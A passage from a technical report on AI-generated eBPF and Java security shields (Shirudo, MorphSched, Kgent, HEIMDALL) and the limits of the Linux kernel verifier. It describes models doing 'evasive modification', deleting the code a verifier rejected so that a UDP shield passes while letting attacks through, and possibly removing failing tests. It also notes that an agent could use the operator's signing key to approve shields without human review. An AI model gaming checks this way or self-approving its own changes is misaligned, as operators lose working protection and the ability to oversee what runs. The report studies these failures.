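OpenAI and Isovalent describe the approval step differently. OpenAI says that security teams control what goes live and that an operator approves each shield. Teams can first watch how a proposed shield would affect their applications without enforcing it. But Cybersecurity360 quotes Isovalent as writing that deployment can be more or less autonomous. Cybersecurity360 also found no approval gate in the documentation apart from the signature.

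In practice, whoever can use the key can approve a shield. The key is in a file on the operator's computer, and Shirudo uses it only if the file's permissions are restrictive. This keeps out other users of that computer, but not necessarily an agent that runs under the operator's account. Cybersecurity360 found instructions for replacing keys, but none for storing them in secure hardware, requiring two people to sign or restricting an agent's use of them. An organisation that wants a person to approve every shield has to arrange this itself, for example by keeping the key on a computer that the agent can't reach.

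Shirudo's threat model, which defines the attacks the project covers, excludes theft of the signing key and mistakes in a shield that an authorised person has signed. If a shield blocks a payment service by mistake, Shirudo can show whose key signed it but not whether the reviewer was right to approve it. Cybersecurity360 advises companies to decide in advance who may sign, whether an agent may do so alone and who is responsible for any damage.

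#### What the hardware record proves

A TPM makes it hard for an intruder to rewrite the record of which shields a machine loaded and removed. But only the parts that the TPM has signed count as evidence, and the event file becomes unreadable once it exceeds 8 MiB, which the developers list as a fault to fix. The monitoring data that Shirudo sends out has no proof of origin. An investigator can establish from the record that a shield was present, but not whether it blocked legitimate requests.

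Old shields are another weakness. Root can't load an unsigned shield but can bring back an earlier version of a signed one, according to Cybersecurity360. The earlier version's signature is still valid even if that version has a bug. The remedy in the threat model is to revoke the key that signed it. Doing so would presumably also invalidate every other shield signed with that key, though operators could limit the disruption by using several keys.

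#### What Shirudo requires and what it shuts out

The restriction on loading also affects legitimate software. It probably explains the conflicts with Cilium, Tetragon and Falco that Cruzado reports, since their loaders don't carry the operator's signature. An unsigned sched_ext scheduler would presumably fail to load too, so an operator who wants both shields and generated schedulers would have to sign the schedulers through the same process.

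Few existing servers can run Shirudo in production. It needs a TPM 2.0 chip, a recent version of the systemd service manager, and a kernel from the eBPF development branch with changes not yet in any released version. It has no compatibility mode for older kernels. Shirudo is therefore poorly suited, for now, to the server fleets that are slow to update and most need a stopgap. Applying a shield doesn't require a reboot, but before applying the first one, an operator would have to install an unreleased kernel and reboot every machine.

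#### The Java4Shell demonstration

OpenAI and Cisco's main public evidence is one test against Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java runtime's optimised routine for decoding Base64. Base64 is a common way of writing binary data as text. Web servers often decode it before the application receives the request, so an attacker could run code on some servers without logging in, according to GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026). Java's developers released a fix on November 17, six days before Shirudo's launch.

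OpenAI's programming agent Codex wrote a shield that added an input check to the decoder. The team attached the shield to Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java, and attempted the attack. The shield rejected the malicious input, and Elasticsearch kept running.

According to Cybernews' *OpenAI, Cisco free Linux shield could mean trouble for cybersec start-ups*, this shield was Java bytecode that Shirudo injected into the application, not an eBPF program. Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* explains that Shirudo uses such changes where eBPF can't block a flaw effectively. The kernel's verifier never examined the shield, so the test provides no evidence that Codex can write a sound kernel program or that the verifier would catch its mistakes. A faulty Java shield would also mostly harm the application it was attached to, while a faulty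 kernel shield could affect every tenant.

The test shows that an agent can write a working check for a real flaw. But the project's builders chose the conditions, and the OpenAI announcement gives no figures for legitimate requests that the shield refused or delayed. The shield blocked one attack, but a variant might still get through.

GitLab recommended a simpler remedy for anyone who couldn't upgrade, which was to turn off the optimised decoder with an existing Java option. The ordinary decoder doesn't have the flaw and is only slightly slower. An agent allowed to change only listed settings could have done this, and a reviewer could have approved it quickly. However, the option requires restarting every Java process, so the generated shield was useful mainly because it avoided a restart.

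Reports differ on whether Java shields require a restart. OpenAI and Linuxiac say the team attached the shield directly to a running Elasticsearch process, but Bisi writes that Java shields load when a suitably configured Java process starts.

A Java agent (an add-on that can modify a Java program, not a language model) can load at startup or attach to a running process, according to *JVM Agent*, part of the documentation for the monitoring tool Jolokia. The two accounts therefore probably describe different ways of using Shirudo. The demonstration used live attachment, while the packaged shields that Bisi describes load at startup.

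Operators may need both. A live change disappears when the process ends, so Splunk's *Attach the Java Agent to a Running JVM Process* recommends also adding a startup setting that reloads the agent after a restart. Without it, a routine restart would silently remove the shield and leave the service vulnerable. Live attachment may also become harder, since Jolokia warns that Java will eventually remove it.

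## What the kernel's verifier proves before a program runs

The verifier checks every eBPF program, signed or not, without running it. It goes through the bytecode one instruction at a time and tracks what each register could contain. If any of those values would break a rule, the kernel refuses to load the program.

### How the verifier follows a program

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two steps. The verifier first works out the paths execution can take and rejects the program if any instruction is unreachable. It then follows the possible paths from the first instruction, simulating how each instruction changes the registers and the stack.

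Each register has a type. At the start, register R1 holds a pointer to the program's context. If the program copies R1 to R2, R2 gets the same type. If the program adds R1 to itself, the result is an ordinary number that the program can't use to read memory, because the sum of two addresses isn't a valid address. The program also can't read a register that it has never written to.

Some types require the program to check a value before using it. A map look-up may find nothing, so its result has the type "pointer to a map value, or null". The program can't read through this pointer until it has compared it with null. On the branch where the pointer isn't null, the verifier changes the type to "pointer to a map value" for that register and every copy of it.

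For each number, the verifier records the smallest and largest possible values and which of the 64 bits are known. A byte that the program has just loaded from memory lies between 0 and 255, so the top 56 bits are known to be 0 and the other eight are unknown. In the documentation, this is written as (0x0; 0xff), where the first value gives the bits known to be 1 and the second marks the unknown bits.

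If the program now sets the bit worth 64, the record becomes (0x40; 0xbf), with one bit known and seven unknown. If it then adds 1, the addition could carry into a ninth bit, so the record becomes (0x0; 0x1ff), which allows any number from 0 to 511, although the true range is 65 to 256. The verifier needs both kinds of record because each can preserve information that the other loses.

The verifier uses comparisons to narrow the range of values a number can have. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier continues with a minimum of 9 on one branch and a maximum of 8 on the other. It handles packet bounds similarly. If the program adds 14 to the packet's start address and finds that the result isn't past the packet's end, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as readable on that branch. The program may then read bytes 0 through 13 but not byte 14.

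#### Skipping paths it has already covered

Twenty if-statements in a row create 2²⁰ paths, which is more than a million. The verifier avoids following them all by storing its record at certain points in the program. When another path reaches the same point, the verifier compares the new record with the stored ones. If the rest of the program was safe with any index from 0 to 15, it must also be safe with an index from 0 to 7, so the verifier skips the rest of the path, which is called pruning. If the index could be anywhere from 0 to 31, the verifier has to continue, because it hasn't checked the values above 15.

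When the verifier compares the records of two paths, it ignores registers whose current values the rest of the program never reads. For example, the records may differ only in register R0, which holds 0 on one path and 1 on the other. If the next instruction overwrites R0 without reading it, the difference can't affect anything, so the verifier treats the records as equal and follows only one of the paths.

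Pruning is safe only if the comparison is right, and an error in the verifier's own code could let an unchecked path through.

### What it checks, and how large a program can be

The verifier is meant to enforce these properties on every path:

- **Memory access.** The program reads and writes directly only in memory that the kernel has made available to it, such as its stack, a packet or a map value, and stays within the bounds. It may use only certain fields of its context.
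- **Pointer types.** The program uses each pointer for the kind of object it points to, and never treats an ordinary number as a pointer.
- **Helper arguments.** The program calls only permitted helpers, and passes each one the kinds of argument it accepts.
- **Locks and references.** If the program takes a lock, it releases the lock before ending. The same applies to references, which stop the kernel from freeing an object, such as a network socket, while the program is using it.
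- **Termination.** The program doesn't run forever.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a program must not overflow the kernel's stack or cause errors such as division by zero. Run-time checks provide some of this protection. The paper also notes that the rules are meant to catch programming errors that could crash or hang the kernel, not to stop malicious authors.

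Loops make termination harder to prove. In an ordinary loop, the verifier compares its record of the program's state at the start and end of each round. If nothing has changed, the next round could repeat the last, so the verifier rejects the loop as possibly endless, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. The verifier accepts the loop if the programmer adds a check that ends it at run time when it continues too long.

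The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives three numerical limits:

| What the kernel limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Length of a program loaded by an unprivileged user | 4,096 instructions |
| Instructions the verifier will analyse for one program | 1 million |
| Stack space | 512 bytes |

The one-million limit applies to the instructions the verifier analyzes, so an instruction counts again each time the verifier reaches it by another path. A loop with 100 instructions in its body would reach the limit after 10,000 iterations if the verifier had to follow every one. The verifier also limits successive branches, nested calls, stored records and maps. According to the documentation, the only way to learn whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

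The verifier sometimes rejects safe programs, so a rejection doesn't mean that a program is dangerous. Jia, Qin and colleagues examined 72 changes that developers of well-known eBPF projects had made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers had to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache for the Memcached data store, needed seven programs for a job that should have taken two. The researchers searched for such cases, so these numbers don't measure how often the verifier rejects safe code.

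### One table, 16 entries and a byte from a packet

Suppose every packet on a network carries its tenant's number in one byte, and an eBPF program counts each tenant's packets. It keeps the counts in a table of 16 eight-byte entries, which takes 128 bytes. The program has already checked that the packet is long enough and that the pointer to the table isn't null.

The first version of the program reads the byte and adds 1 to the matching entry. The engineer knows that the network uses only the numbers 0 to 15, but the verifier has to allow for any byte from 0 to 255. Entry i starts at byte 8i of the table, so entry 255 would occupy bytes 2,040 to 2,047, while the table ends at byte 127. The verifier therefore rejects the program, even if no packet with a number above 15 ever arrives.

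The engineer then adds a bounds check:

```c
index = packet[OFFSET];   /* 0 to 255 */
if (index > 15)
        return PASS;      /* 16 to 255: table not used */
table[index] += 1;        /* 0 to 15: bytes 0 to 127 */
return PASS;
```

The check creates two branches. In the first, the index is between 16 and 255, and the program ends without accessing the table. In the second, the index is between 0 and 15. The last entry the program can reach starts at byte 8 × 15 = 120 and ends at byte 127, so every access stays within the table's 128 bytes and the verifier accepts the program.

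The engineer could also have replaced the check with an instruction that keeps only the lowest four bits of the index. The verifier would accept this too, because it limits the index to between 0 and 15. But the instruction turns 16 into 0, so if the network ever adds a tenant with that number, the program will count its packets as tenant 0's. A model trying to get past a rejection could choose either repair, and the verifier's output would not show which one is correct.

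Now suppose someone adds one more rule before the final line to drop the packet if the index is 3, so tenant 3 loses all its traffic. The verifier follows the extra branch, where the program changes only bytes 24 to 31 of the table and then returns a number that the hook allows. It accepts this program too, because none of the verifier's rules require that tenant 3 receive packets.

### What lies outside the proof

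The verifier has no description of a program's purpose, so it can't distinguish a program that blocks an attack from one that blocks legitimate customers.

The verifier is even less able to prove fairness, because it checks one run at a time and starvation develops over many. Each time the kernel calls the scheduler that always serves the web service's queue first, the code picks a task, touches only permitted memory and ends quickly. The batch job waits a long time because thousands of these calls happen in a row, none of which breaks a rule.

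Confidentiality depends on the type of program. According to the Linux kernel documentation, tracing programs can read arbitrary memory through certain helpers, but networking programs don't have access to those helpers. One helper lets a tracing program overwrite the memory of the ordinary program running at the time. The kernel prints a warning whenever someone loads a program that uses this helper. For unprivileged users, the verifier can forbid all pointer arithmetic so that kernel addresses don't leak.

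The proof also doesn't cover the code inside the helpers a program calls. The verifier checks the arguments passed to a helper, but the helper itself is ordinary kernel code and can be complicated. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, counted 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 and found that about a third of them can lead to calls to 500 or more other kernel functions. They also found a helper that crashed the kernel when an accepted program passed it a structure containing a null pointer, because the verifier hadn't checked the structure's contents. They found fixes for 18 security-related bugs in helpers in the kernel's records for 2021 and 2022.

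### Programs that end far too late

A program that the verifier has proved will end may still run for a long time. Jia, Sahu and colleagues wrote a program that passed the verifier and ran it for 800 seconds. It nested calls to a helper that repeats a function a set number of times. Throughout the run, the program held a lock that prevents the kernel from freeing old data, which caused stalls in the kernel. The researchers calculated that, with more nesting, a program could run for millions of years.

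Sahu's *BPF termination* gives a milder example from the same year. A loop of 1,000 iterations contains a loop of 100,000 iterations, and each inner iteration prints a short message. The program takes about two minutes to run. The verifier will analyse at most a million instructions, so it evidently accepts such a loop without following all 100 million iterations, and its limit on analysis therefore doesn't limit running time.

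Linux has since gained loops that the kernel can end at run time. One version forces an exit after 8,388,608 iterations. LWN describes this limit as a circuit breaker, since a normal program should never reach it. Another version, which a developer proposed in March 2025 and the kernel has adopted, uses a clock to end the loop after about 250 milliseconds. In tests that accompanied the kernel patches, an empty loop reached the iteration limit in 3 milliseconds, while the timed version completed about 590 million iterations in 250 milliseconds.

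These limits are loose. To save time, the clock version in that test checked the time only once every 65,535 rounds, so if each round took 10 microseconds, more than half a second would pass between checks. According to the Linux kernel commit message, a loop may run for longer than 250 milliseconds, and a limit on a whole program's running time is deferred until the kernel can cancel a running program.

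Safely cancelling a running eBPF program is difficult because it may be holding a lock or a reference. The talk abstract *When BPF programs need to die* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) notes that eBPF had a way for programs to end themselves after an error but couldn't automatically release what they held. In February 2025, Juntong Deng shared experimental patches meant as a step towards letting the kernel interrupt running programs (Alden, 2025). At that point, a verified program could still run for much longer than the kernel could tolerate.

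A fixed time limit would also miss most of the delay that tenants are likely to suffer. The program in the earlier example filled a whole processor core but took only 2 microseconds per run, so a 250-millisecond limit would never have stopped it.

### Nine kinds of bug that the verifier accepts

The best evidence on what gets past the verifier comes from *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026), which describes nine classes of bug and reports that the verifier in Linux 6.8 accepted an example of each. The paper presents Heimdall, a tool that uses a language model to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory and type errors.

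| Class of bug | What the program does wrong | Why the verifier can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised stack | Sends out stack memory that it never filled | The kernel waives the rule against this for loaders with CAP_PERFMON |
| Unchecked helper result | Uses a buffer although the helper failed to fill it | The program may access the buffer either way |
| Pointer and size mismatch | Copies more or fewer bytes than the object contains | The bytes stay within the program's own buffer |
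| Confused action codes | Returns a number that means "pass" at one hook and "drop" at another | Any whole number is a valid result for some program types |
| Ordinary C mistakes | Assigns a value where it should compare two | Both operations are safe |
| Wrong context type | Reads the context as if it were attached to another hook | The position it reads is valid at both hooks |
| Wrong map type | Reads two network addresses as a single byte count | Both take up the same number of bytes |
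| Error taken for a value | Stores a negative error code as a large positive number | The bytecode treats both as plain numbers |
| Shifted ring-buffer pointer | Hands back the middle of a record instead of its start | The verifier has failed to enforce its own rule |

Only the shifted pointer breaks the verifier's guarantee. eBPF programs send records to ordinary software through a queue called a ring buffer, and a program must return exactly the pointer it received. Returning a different one can damage kernel memory, which the verifier exists to prevent. The example resembles two published verifier flaws.

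The other eight classes fall outside the contract. In most of them, the compiler discards the information the verifier would need. In the C source, a number may be declared as an error code, or eight bytes as two addresses, but the bytecode contains only numbers and positions in memory. The uninitialised stack is an exception, because the verifier has a rule that a program must write to its stack before reading it. Linux deliberately drops this rule for loaders with the capability that tracing tools need, leaving the programmer to initialise the memory.

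#### How Heimdall finds them

Heimdall compares the bytecode of the C program with that of the Rust translation. For every input x, which includes the context and the contents of the maps, it tries to prove that

S(x) ⇒ C(x) = R(x).

C(x) and R(x) are everything the C and Rust programs return, store in maps and send out. S(x) is the condition that every helper succeeds and that unwritten memory contains zeros. A solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the language model decides whether the translation is wrong or the original program has a bug. Removing either part of S also exposes bugs that appear only when a helper fails or when old data is left in memory.

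For 109 of 115 real programs, Heimdall produced a translation that it proved equivalent in this sense. Using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Dasu and colleagues also found nine bugs in nine real programs. Eight of the bugs were in programs from this collection, and one came from a separate analysis of Katran, the load balancer Meta uses in production. The developers acknowledged and fixed eight of the nine. The remaining bug is in BMC, which has been inactive since 2021.

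The researchers also tested how reliably Heimdall finds bugs by giving it 34 programs, including 16 in which they had planted a bug. It found 13 of the bugs and raised no false alarms on the other 18 programs. It missed one of the remaining three because the model had copied a data leak into the Rust version, which therefore behaved identically to the original, so the comparison found no difference.

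#### What the real bugs did

The largest leak was in filetop, a tool that shows which files are busiest. To record a file's name, it copied 4,096 bytes of kernel memory, enough to fill its buffer, although most names are far shorter. Each copy could therefore put about 4 KB of neighbouring kernel memory into a map that ordinary software could read. The verifier had checked that the buffer was large enough, but it could not determine where the name ended.

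The leaked bytes included kernel addresses. Linux moves its own code to a random address each time the machine boots, so that an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't know where that code is. The researchers could work out the kernel's location from filetop's output. They did the same with bashreadline, which records commands typed into a shell. It always sent 84 bytes, however short the command was, and the unused part contained old data from the stack.

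On most machines, only an administrator could read this output directly, so neither bug lets every tenant see kernel memory. But monitoring tools often send their data to other machines, where more people may be able to read it. An unprivileged user could also influence how much bashreadline leaked, by typing shorter commands.

BMC's bug could drop legitimate packets. Some BMC programs run at an early network hook called XDP, where a return value of 2 means "pass", while others run at the traffic control hook, where 2 means "drop". Two of the traffic control programs returned the XDP code for "pass" in certain cases, and a test in the kernel confirmed that this discarded a packet. The problem is the same as in the tenant 3 example, except that here the programmer caused it by accident.

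The remaining bugs did less damage. Two tools cut off command names after eight bytes, and Katran overwrote a value in its statistics because someone had typed one equals sign instead of two.

#### What this means for generated programs

People wrote all of these programs, and several of the tools are in wide use. A model that learns from such code, or starts from it, can repeat the same mistakes. Some of the models that Dasu and colleagues tested reproduced in Rust the oversized reads from two of the tools, even though Rust offered a safer function for the purpose.

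The same experiments show that acceptance by the verifier is weak evidence of correctness. The researchers asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to translate 51 programs without Heimdall's help, and to keep working until it believed each translation was equivalent to the original. The verifier accepted 49 of the translations, but Heimdall could prove only 11 equivalent. The gap overstates the number of serious mistakes, since some translations failed only because they kept data in a different place. Still, many stored wrong values or skipped an update. With Heimdall's feedback, the same model produced 50 equivalent translations, at an average cost of about $4 each.

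In a test of ten programs translated from C to Rust, most also ran slower than the originals, and the slowest was 89% slower on average. At a busy hook, a translation that fixes a leak could therefore take noticeably more processor time from tenants.

Heimdall's proof also needs an original program to compare with. Someone who asks a model for a new scheduler or shield usually has none, and Heimdall can't check whether the new program does what its author intended. Its rules about filling memory, using the right sizes and handling errors would still apply to a new program written in Rust. Those rules would have caught the leaks in filetop and bashreadline, but a program that drops tenant 3's packets could satisfy all of them.

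## How models write kernel programs and repair rejected ones

Zheng and colleagues had Claude Code try three times to write a scheduler from an empty folder. One attempt succeeded, after 221 model calls and at least 15 rounds of writing and correcting. The other two failed after six and eight minutes.

The same researchers then built SchedCP, which gives an agent better tools. The agent searches a library of existing schedulers and tries to configure one. If that isn't enough, it patches one or builds a new one from parts in the library. Generating a new scheduler took about 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45, roughly a thirteenth of the unaided time and cost. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that starting from an empty folder caused much of the trouble.

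### Checking a program against the request

The verifier does not check whether a program does what the user asked. Yusheng Zheng, who led the SchedCP work, had worked on this problem earlier. His team's 2024 slides, *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, show a generated program that passed the compiler and the verifier but ignored IPv6 connections and printed port numbers with their bytes in the wrong order.

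Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Kgent*, added a check for such mistakes. Their system works in four steps:

1. It adds similar examples to the user's request, and GPT-4 writes a program.
2. GPT-4 adds conditions that should hold before and after the program uses certain kernel functions. It bases them on the request and on a collection of machine-written descriptions of those functions.
3. A symbolic execution tool, which treats inputs as unknowns and so covers many cases at once, looks for an input that breaks a condition.
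4. If it finds none, Kgent removes the conditions and submits the program to the kernel's verifier.

If step 3 or 4 fails, Kgent adds the error message to the request and starts again. After three failures, it prompts the user for more detail.

The researchers tested Kgent on 40 requests and inspected the results by hand. Given only the examples, GPT-4 wrote 12 correct programs and one incorrect program that the verifier accepted. With error messages as feedback, it wrote 24 correct programs and three incorrect ones that were accepted. The complete system wrote 32 correct programs and one incorrect one that was accepted. The rise from one to three accepted but incorrect programs could be chance, but it makes sense that feedback would get more programs past the verifier, including some incorrect ones.

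These results provide little evidence about schedulers, because Kgent mostly wrote programs in bpftrace, a concise scripting language for observing the kernel. When the researchers tried libbpf, a C library for larger eBPF programs, the symbolic execution tool rarely finished. Without that tool, accuracy was 37.5% for libbpf programs and 60% for bpftrace programs.

The conditions can also be wrong, because a model writes them. In the paper's example, a user asks for the addresses and ports of every new connection over IPv4 and IPv6. Port numbers are two bytes long, and networks send those bytes in the opposite order to the one most servers use. If a program doesn't swap them, port 443 appears as 47873.

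GPT-4's first draft didn't swap the bytes of the source or destination port. The conditions required it to swap both, so Kgent sent the draft back, and the next draft did so. This corrected the destination port but broke the source port, which Linux already keeps in the server's own byte order. The new draft also still formatted every address as IPv4.

### Acceptance rates for network programs

Congestion control is the part of the kernel that sets how fast a computer sends data when the network is busy. Sending too fast harms other users of the same connection. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write one congestion-control function inside a fixed template.

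Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier on the first attempt, and 19 more passed after the model received the error text. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic, which eBPF doesn't support, and missing checks for division by zero. In the same project, 92% of the model's functions for a web cache, which runs outside the kernel, compiled on the first attempt.

The accepted programs behaved very differently. On an emulated 12-megabit connection, the least effective used 23% of the available bandwidth and the most effective used 98%. The average queuing delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. The researchers treat this as a useful variety of policies to choose from, but an operator who installed the first program that passed the verifier could have left about three-quarters of the bandwidth unused.

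In *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control*, Zhang, Bagheri and Xu (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to adapt existing congestion-control programs for people who stream live video from home. Each program had to give the stream enough bandwidth, leave some for other devices in the home, and slow down when the network kept losing packets. After two rounds of feedback, every program in one group compiled and passed the eBPF check, but some still failed at least one of these requirements.

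The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the error messages. A compiler error names a function or variable, while a poor result in a network test doesn't show which line caused it.

Of 30 first drafts examined by hand, 27 used a wrong formula for throughput, and six misread the unit of the round-trip time, the time a packet and its reply take. Linux stores this value in eighths of a microsecond, so a program that treats it as microseconds computes 400 milliseconds when the real time is 50. The verifier can't catch this error because the value is a valid number either way. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

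### How MorphSched builds a scheduler

A scheduler is harder to generate than a single function, because its eBPF half and its Rust half have to match. MorphSched, which uses GPT-5.5, therefore divides the work into stages:

1. **An intermediate description.** The model describes the policy in a structured format before writing any C or Rust. One rule for the Redis data store covers the moment when Redis becomes ready to run. It gives Redis a high priority in its own queue, along with a guard against starvation.
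2. **A frozen interface.** The model writes two short files that define the maps, settings and statistics that the two halves share. MorphSched then freezes these files.
3. **Two code generators.** One model session writes the eBPF half and another writes the Rust half at the same time. Neither can change the interface.
4. **A static alignment check.** MorphSched compares the names and structures in both halves with the frozen interface before it compiles anything.
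5. **A trial.** MorphSched compiles the scheduler, submits it to the verifier, loads it and measures its performance.

Because the interface between the eBPF and Rust halves is frozen, MorphSched can identify which half has to change when the two don't match. Suppose the eBPF half counts waiting tasks in a variable named `queued`, and the Rust half tries to read one named `waiting`. If the interface didn't fix the name, a model might change both halves and create a new mismatch.

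The model may write only four files in the project, and engineers wrote the rest. The model also gets a list of 58 kernel functions and their argument types, which should reduce calls to functions that don't exist.

#### Repair with backtracking

MorphSched handles faulty code and poor policies differently. If a scheduler runs safely but misses its performance target, the model revises the intermediate description or combines parts of two earlier ones. If the code fails to compile, fails verification or goes wrong at run time, the model keeps the description and repairs the code.

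In an ordinary repair loop, the model repeatedly corrects its latest version. If version A lacks a null check, a clumsy fix might produce version B with a different error, and further fixes might produce versions C and D with still more errors. The model then continues from D, which contains the clutter those fixes added.

MorphSched instead records the versions as points in a graph, with each repair as a link between two of them. When errors keep accumulating along one path, MorphSched abandons it, summarises what went wrong, and returns to an earlier version, such as A. It then instructs the model not to repeat the failed approach.

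Zhang and colleagues report the outcomes of 69 iterations in a selection of their tests:

| Outcome | Iterations |
|---|---|
| Failed to compile or pass the verifier | 12 |
| Missed the performance target | 33 |
| Accepted | 24 |

Of the 69 versions, 57 passed the compiler and the verifier, but most of those were not good enough. The real failure rate may be higher, because the table omits errors from runs the researchers did not select. For each combination of programs, they selected a run that ended in an accepted scheduler if they had one, and otherwise the run with the best score.

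In two tests, the researchers removed the repair graph and the memory of earlier policies together, and more versions failed. The tests therefore don't show how much the repair graph alone contributed.

### Why a rejected program is hard to repair

When the verifier rejects a program, its log can show the state it recorded for each register after every instruction. The log ends with an error at the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier in the program.

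Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 verifier rejections from programming forums, code repositories and the kernel's tests. In 47% of them, the kernel returned only EINVAL, a generic error code for an invalid argument. The message at the end of the verifier's log was more specific but still ambiguous. The most common message appeared in 28 cases, which had nine different root causes.

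In 191 cases, the program had a bug. These bugs fell under 12 root causes, 10 of them specific to eBPF, such as reading a packet without checking its length on every path. A model that knows C well can therefore still lack the eBPF knowledge it needs.

In the other 44 cases, the source code was correct, and the fix belonged in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). This fits what Jia, Qin and colleagues found, that developers often have to rewrite safe programs to get them accepted. It also creates a risk for automatic repair, because a model that treats every rejection as proof of a bug will change correct code.

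One of the 44 programs looked for a UDP header after either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header. It checked that the UDP header lay inside the packet and then read the port number. The compiler merged the IPv4 and IPv6 branches in a way that made the verifier record the pointer as the plain number 40. The verifier then rejected the line that read the port, with the message "invalid mem access 'scalar'".

The verifier rejected another program with the same message because its author had actually used a plain number as an address. That program needed a correction to its source code, while the first needed only a change in how the compiler arranged the instructions. A model given only the message might have deleted the first program's IPv6 branch. There would then have been nothing to merge, and the verifier would probably have accepted a program that no longer handled IPv6.

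#### Better error reports

Zheng, Ji and colleagues built bpfix, a tool that uses the log to work out what information the verifier needed and where it lost that information. For the UDP program, bpfix reports that the register held a packet pointer, shows the step at which the verifier began treating it as a number, and recommends using a pointer that the verifier still recognises.

In a test of bpfix's reports, the Qwen3.6 27B model had one attempt at each of 75 repair tasks, 35 of them simplified from real open-source projects. It repaired 22 programs when given the verifier's raw log and 38 when given the bpfix report instead. With one retry, the numbers rose to 30 and 44. A larger model, GLM 5.2, repaired 28 programs with the raw log and 38 with the report on its first attempt. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and stronger models might repair more programs from the raw log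 and so gain less from bpfix.

Developers can also catch some faults before the verifier runs. *IteRate* (2026) describes an agent that writes eBPF programs to choose Wi-Fi transmission rates. Before compiling a program, the system checks the source code for violations of five rules, such as unchecked array indexes and data structures too large for the 512-byte stack. Each warning includes a line number, so the agent doesn't have to work out the location from the verifier's log. If the verifier still rejects the program, the agent receives the log as well.

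### Repairs that remove the program's function

An automatic repair loop often ends when the verifier accepts the program. Since the verifier doesn't check whether the program does its intended job, a model can end the loop by deleting the code that caused the error, even if that code was the reason for writing the program. Zhang and colleagues call this evasive modification. They also describe defensive accumulation, in which a model keeps adding redundant checks to try to satisfy the verifier. They designed MorphSched's repair graph to prevent both but don't report how often either happens.

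Suppose a service on UDP port 9000 has a serious flaw, and an operator wants a shield that drops every IPv4 packet sent to that port. The port number comes after the IPv4 header, which is usually 20 bytes long but can be as long as 60. Each packet states the length of its own header. A model writes this first version, in which `packet` points to the start of the IPv4 header:

```c
udp = packet + header_length;        /* length read from the packet */
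if (destination_port(udp) == 9000)
        return DROP;
return PASS;
```

The verifier rejects it, because a short packet might end before the port number. The right repair is to keep the first line and add a check against the end of the packet. The model makes a different repair:

```c
udp = packet + 20;                   /* length now fixed */
if (udp + 8 > packet_end)
        return PASS;
if (destination_port(udp) == 9000)
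        return DROP;
return PASS;
```

This version passes the verifier and blocks ordinary packets to port 9000. But an attacker can add four bytes of optional data to the IPv4 header, making it 24 bytes long. The program then reads part of the optional data as the port number. Because that value isn't 9000, the program lets the packet through, and the attacker can reach the vulnerable service even though the shield is running.

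A reviewer who reads only the final version could easily miss this, because the bounds check is correct and the code looks tidy. The problem is easier to see when the reviewer compares the two versions and can ask why the model removed `header_length` when the verifier had reported a missing check.

A behavioural test would catch the problem if it included an unusual header:

| Test packet | Required result | Result after the repair |
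|---|---|---|
| Port 9000, 20-byte header | Drop | Drop |
| Port 9000, 24-byte header | Drop | Pass |
| Port 53, 20-byte header | Pass | Pass |

A test that only replayed a known attack with an ordinary header would miss the removal of the header length. The tests should therefore come from the original request, not the repaired code, and the model shouldn't be able to change them. Otherwise, it could also remove the failing test.

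Redundant checks can also do harm. If a shield returns PASS when a redundant check fails, it lets those packets through without filtering them. If it returns DROP, it may block legitimate traffic. In a scheduler, extra checks may also add delay every time a task wakes.

#### How often accepted repairs are wrong

The 75 repair tasks give the clearest measurement. A repair counted as successful only if it passed tests of the program's function and meaning as well as the verifier. The failures that Zheng, Ji and colleagues report at each stage give these totals for a single attempt:

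| Model and error report | Accepted by the verifier | Passed all tests | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, raw log | 53 | 22 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, bpfix | 64 | 38 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2, raw log | 64 | 28 | 36 |
| GLM 5.2, bpfix | 69 | 38 | 31 |

With the raw log, more than half of the repairs that the verifier accepted were wrong. These totals don't show how many of the wrong repairs deleted something important and how many had other faults. Still, a loop that stopped once the verifier accepted a program would have treated every one of these wrong repairs as finished.

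The bpfix reports reduced the share of accepted repairs that failed the other tests from 58% to 41% for Qwen3.6 and from 56% to 45% for GLM 5.2, probably because a model that knows which check to restore has less need to experiment with the rest of the program.

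## Where the verifier itself is wrong, and what could strengthen or replace it

A repair that removes half of a program's function leaves the kernel intact, as long as the verifier correctly accepted the result. But the verifier is a large C program with its own bugs. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rules it is meant to enforce, and people have repeatedly found programs that show the Linux verifier is unsound. Other programs passed a correct check and then triggered a bug elsewhere in the kernel.

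### How an accepted program can break the kernel

The verifier accepts the program that counts packets in a table of 16 entries because the index is at most 15. If a mistake in the verifier's arithmetic made it record a maximum of 15 for an index that can reach 16, the program could write to bytes 128 to 135, just past the end of the table, where the kernel may keep something else.

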